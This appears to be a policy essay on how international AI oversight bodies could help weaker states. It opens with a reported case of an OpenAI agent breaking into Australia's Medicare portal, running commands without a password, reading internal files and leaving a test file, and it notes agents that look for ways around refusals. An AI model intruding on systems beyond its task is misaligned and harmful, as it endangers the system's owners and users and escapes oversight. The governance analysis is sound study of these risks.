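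The agent found a way to make the website's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and left a small test file behind. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, as TechRadar reports in *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI safety institute heard nothing for nine days.

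The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But Australia is a rich country with a safety institute and a signals intelligence agency that could help investigate, and its systems still failed to detect the breach. The prime minister said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

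Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Some of these organisations are probably in countries where no official could check the company's account.

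Checking it would be hard for anyone. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records for such incidents, using around 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No small government could repeat that search. But its officials could learn which part of the records to ask for, how much a lack of evidence proves, and which of their own systems the same agent might have visited, all without knowing how to train a model.

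The case supports some kinds of help more than others. Better website security might have stopped the agent without any AI specialists, but no training course would have made OpenAI report sooner. That requires a rule such as mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. A body that only hosts bargaining could get its members to agree on a common reporting deadline. The World Internet Conference cites as a precedent the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges states to promptly warn others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

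A reporting deadline helps only if somebody reads the report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a later World Internet Conference study, examined public information on 24 countries. Only six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven had them for warning other countries or holding joint exercises. Fewer than 40 per cent had them for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and related safety audits.

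These figures probably overstate how well prepared the world as a whole is. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are low-income or lower-middle-income, and the researchers chose countries partly because information about them was available. Public information can also make a government look better prepared than it is. The study counts whether a country has an official channel for reporting incidents, and an inbox like the one at Services Australia could count whether or not it worked.

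### What would the proposals equalise?

In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues set out four models for international AI institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. A commission would build expert agreement about risks, much as the UN's Scientific Panel now tries to do. A governance organisation would set standards and help governments apply them. A safety project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. A "collaborative" would develop frontier AI and spread access to it, including to countries that could not build it. Ho and colleagues recognised that wider access could also spread dangerous technology. Their models are useful mainly as a reminder that one institution need not do all four jobs.

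Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same two purposes as the IAEA. It would set safety standards and check that companies and data centres follow them, and it would share the benefits of AI, which could include help with skills and computing infrastructure. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would correspond to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose regulation the agency had found compliant.

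The chips agreement would thus equalise access to chips only among states that already regulate frontier AI well enough to qualify. A government without regulators could not qualify, so the reward would go to the states that need the least help, unless the agency first helped the others. The reward would also be worth almost nothing to a country that could never afford a large data centre. It would matter much more to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy advanced chips in bulk and would lose a great deal if sales stopped, especially as chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile.

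Belfield acknowledges that critics may call his agreement unfair for allowing only some states to have a dangerous capability, as they do with the nuclear treaty. He also expects attempts at smuggling. He replies that chip controls already exist, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. This is a fair answer for China, which the controls target directly, but it is less persuasive for countries that the controls hardly affect, since the agreement would add conditions for them.

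Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify governments' regulation rather than inspect companies itself. Belfield compares their plan to the Financial Action Task Force, which also assesses whole countries. Under such a scheme, a whole country could lose market access because its regulator was weak, so help with compliance would matter even more.

Work on benefit sharing starts from money and the use of AI rather than regulation. France's national AI commission suggested a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The French mechanism would equalise computing power for developing countries if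 somebody contributed, while the clause would equalise income, potentially for everyone, if the profits came. A country could benefit from either and still be unable to judge whether an AI model used in its hospitals was safe.

Okolo and Raji are concerned with this kind of dependence in the "Global Majority", their term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that the world economy has marginalised. These countries often adopt AI systems trained on Western data and rules written for Western governments. Okolo and Raji want them to have more capacity for AI research and policymaking, as a matter of fairness and not as a reward for compliance. Policymaking capacity matters because passing an AI bill is much easier than finding people who can carry it out. A Nigerian bill they cite, for example, would require risk assessments of AI systems, but it doesn't sort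 risks into levels or set the technical specifications that would make its principles workable.

The World Internet Conference's 2025 report instead proposes equalising burdens by matching each state's duties to its development and technical ability. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing frontier models, and the countries those models affect would keep "supervisory rights" over the assessments. The report also suggests debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building capacity, which would give their finance ministries a reason to support AI training. It recommends a single platform, centred on the UN, to set standards, build capacity and oversee compliance.

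Cai and Guan propose that countries with the weakest institutions begin with basic data protection, open procurement and trained regulators, then add shared regional tools, and only later take on the evaluation of models. Within three years, each of the least developed countries would have at least a few certified technical regulators. Every region would also have a shared computing centre with 10,000 or more high-end chips, and the poorest countries would get cheap time on it. They warn against treating technology transfer as capacity building, because a country that gets machines without people to maintain them depends on the supplier again once the project ends.

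Their order makes sense for a ministry with three technical staff, since testing frontier models is of little use if nobody can write a contract for buying software. But an agent like the one that entered the Medicare site can reach a country at any stage, so somebody would have to judge frontier models on that country's behalf until it could do so itself.

The World Internet Conference's 2026 report recommends sharing test methods, evaluation tools and case records with countries that lack them, and using readiness assessments to set "phased capacity-building priorities". It also suggests low-cost public tools in local languages, with success judged by whether people use and maintain them. This is a better measure than the number of officials who attended a course. The earlier report was more critical of phased aid, which it found fragmented and too brief to have lasting effects. The two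 positions are compatible if the phases belong to a continuing programme rather than a series of temporary projects.

### Thirty days to object

Suppose governments have created an oversight body with 100 members. A company in one of the strongest member countries has built a new AI agent, and the body's experts have approved its safety assessment. The company can sell the agent in every member country unless a member successfully contests the assessment within 30 days.

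One member has three million people, no AI laboratory and only one official who follows AI, and she also covers data protection and telecoms. Her government still pays pensions through an old website. She has read about the Medicare breach and wants to know whether anyone tested what the agent does when an old website blocks it. The answer is in a technical annex that she can't interpret. She has 30 days to challenge the entire assessment, which is as long as OpenAI took to tell Australia about a breach it had already found.

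If the body only hosts bargaining, she receives the same papers as everyone else. She can look for a professor at home, ask a friendly government or hire a consultant, though many people with the right skills work for AI companies. By day 30, she probably has a good question but no objection that the company's engineers couldn't rebut. The body records that no member objected. Its staff have been neutral, and the decision is legitimate if formal consent is enough, but on Christiano's view her silence creates a much weaker duty to accept the result.

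Simple changes to the procedure would help her even here. The body could require a plain summary of every assessment, and pause the deadline whenever a company was late to answer a member's question. Both rules would apply to every member, so they fit the body's role as a forum.

In a body with both roles, she can call its help desk on day 2. Within a few days, someone there who knows the tests explains that the company tried the agent only on modern websites. This is probably the quickest way for her to understand the problem. But the help desk's colleagues approved the assessment, so if the desk helped her write an objection, the body would be attacking its own work. The same conflict stops WTO staff from acting as a country's lawyers. On day 8 she has a clear finding and 22 days left, but nobody to argue for her.

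A legally separate assistance centre could argue a weaker member's case, as the Advisory Centre on WTO Law does in trade disputes. She calls it on day 2, and it gives her a lawyer and two testers who work only for her government. They first need to see the company's detailed test records. They have four weeks to read the records and write the objection if they already have security clearance, but only about a week if the checks take 20 days. The centre would therefore need to settle its right of access before any dispute began. It would also have to handle disagreements among its clients, since another poor member might want the same agent in its hospitals as soon as possible.

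The fourth design phases in obligations as help arrives, as the WTO's customs agreement does. For example, her government might not have to report incidents within three days until somebody had paid for a reporting office. That is fair to her government, but it doesn't help with the 30-day deadline, because the design delays only duties, and contesting an assessment is a right. If the deadline also waited for help, one slow donor could hold up a product in 100 countries, and the strong members would never agree to that. A compromise would let the sale go ahead but allow her government to reopen the assessment once it had a trained adviser, though the company might have replaced the model by then.

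A poor country that installs a customs computer three years late still gets most of the benefit, but one that waits three years for the right to question frontier models could miss several generations of them. Some duties can't safely wait either. A country can phase in duties whose delay mainly affects itself, such as running a national register of AI systems, but not a ban on hosting secret training runs. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries where companies could train dangerous models out of reach of the rules.

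| | Forum only | One body with both roles | Forum with a separate centre | Obligations phased in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely result on day 30 | A question, but no objection | A clear finding, but no advocate | A full objection, if the team sees the records in time | No extra help, unless the deadline waits too |
| Neutrality | Staff help no member | At risk once a dispute starts | Best protected | Depends on fair rules about who qualifies |
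| Legitimacy | Rests on formal consent | Stronger if the help arrives | Stronger if weaker members help to govern the centre | No member owes what it cannot yet do |
| United States and China | Asks least of them | Asks most of them | They need not join the centre, but must let it see records | Invites a dispute over China's status |
| Sensitive information | Members may get only a thin summary | One organisation to protect | Two organisations to protect | Can wait until a member can protect it |
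| Funding | Small, from dues | Large, and donors may steer it | An endowment could protect it | Donors who want compliance have reason to pay |

A separate centre works best in the hypothetical, provided it gets the records. It can also be combined with phased obligations, so her government could have extra time to set up its reporting office and still have a team to argue its case.

### Would the United States, China and the companies cooperate?

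Whatever its design, the body may have to start without the United States or China. The United States objects even to the UN's Scientific Panel, and China has set up WAICO. Belfield thinks the most likely outcome is an agency of US allies without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage.

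If the United States or China stayed out, the body could not count on test records from that country's companies. Weaker members might then have well-trained specialists with no confidential material to read. A forum only for the United States and China would have plenty of records but exclude every other country. Both countries could join more easily if the body demanded little of them, but it would have little to oversee if it never obtained test records.

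An assistance centre could start work before any of this is settled, because it needs only clients and money. It could test models that anyone can download, explain public safety reports and help governments respond when a company tells them about an incident. Australia's experience suggests there would be demand. The centre would have less information than the companies do, but its staff would already be trained if a larger body ever gained access to the records.

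Companies have good reasons to be careful with those records. A full safety assessment may contain trade secrets, describe unfixed weaknesses, or explain how to get dangerous help from a model. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. To avoid similar resistance, Belfield would confine inspections to the largest data centres. Inspectors might only check a random sample of chips for tampering, while remote checks could show that chips were in use without revealing what they were computing.

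Such checks can help reveal a secret training run, but they can't show the official whether a company tested its agent on old websites. To learn that, she needs somebody she trusts to read the results. The body could give all members a summary and let cleared specialists read the rest in a secure room. If the company's home government granted the clearances, it could exclude the company's best critics. The body would therefore need its own clearance rules, which should apply equally to specialists from rich and poor members.

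### Sixty specialists or twelve hundred?

Suppose that judging an assessment properly takes 12 specialists. Giving each of the 100 members its own team would take 1,200 people, while a shared unit of 60 plus one liaison officer per member would take 160. At an assumed $150,000 per person per year, the separate teams would cost $180 million and the shared arrangement $24 million.

The saving is large because the members would mostly read the same assessments. A unit of 60 could also employ specialists that a team of 12 could not justify, such as somebody who works only on biological risks. But if every challenge took 12 people for the full 30 days, the unit could handle only five separate challenges at once. The body would need a rule for deciding who waits, and it would be unfortunate if the members that paid the most went first.

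A pooled unit would also be easier to staff. Okolo and Raji describe how rich countries and large companies draw talented researchers away from poorer countries with better pay and equipment. Poorer countries could lose the trained regulators that Cai and Guan want in the same way. A pooled unit could pay enough to keep its staff, though it might recruit them from the ministries it was meant to help.

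Members lose independent judgement by pooling. Suppose each national team has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw, and the teams err independently. The chance that at least one of ten teams spots it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If the shared unit is much better than any single team and has a 70 per cent chance, it will still miss the flaw 30 per cent of the time, and then all 100 members miss it.

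The advantage of separate teams depends on their independence. If all ten used the same tests and took the same courses, they would tend to overlook the same things. In the extreme case, ten teams would be no better than one, and their 30 per cent would be far worse than the shared unit's 70. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report notes that the same model can produce different conclusions under different benchmarks and red-team tasks. It treats this as a problem to solve, since regulators have little use for results that nobody can compare. But some disagreement between testers is worth keeping, because it shows where a conclusion depends on the choice of test.

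Separate teams would also raise more false alarms. If each of ten independent teams had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, the chance that at least one would object would be about 40 per cent. Companies and their governments would complain, with some justification.

None of these probabilities comes from measurement. Without a shared unit, most members would realistically have no specialists, so they have almost no independence to lose by pooling. Pooling would mainly reduce the independence of countries that could afford their own team but dropped it because the shared one was cheaper. The body could encourage those countries to keep their institutes and publish their disagreements with the unit.

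It could also divide the 60 specialists into three teams of 20 that used different methods and did not see one another's drafts. If each team had a 50 per cent chance of spotting the flaw and their errors were independent, at least one would spot it 87.5 per cent of the time. Belfield suggests that national safety institutes specialise instead, so that one might study how models work internally while another concentrated on biological risks. That gets more expertise out of the same budget, but leaves nobody to check the specialists in each field.

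The liaison officers matter more than their small share of the expertise suggests. A unit can report that an agent tends to look for ways around a refusal, but it can't decide whether a country with an old pensions website should accept that risk in return for cheaper public services. The liaison officer has to put that choice to her ministers and notice if the unit's advice reflects its donors' interests. She also needs a deputy to read warnings when she is on leave.
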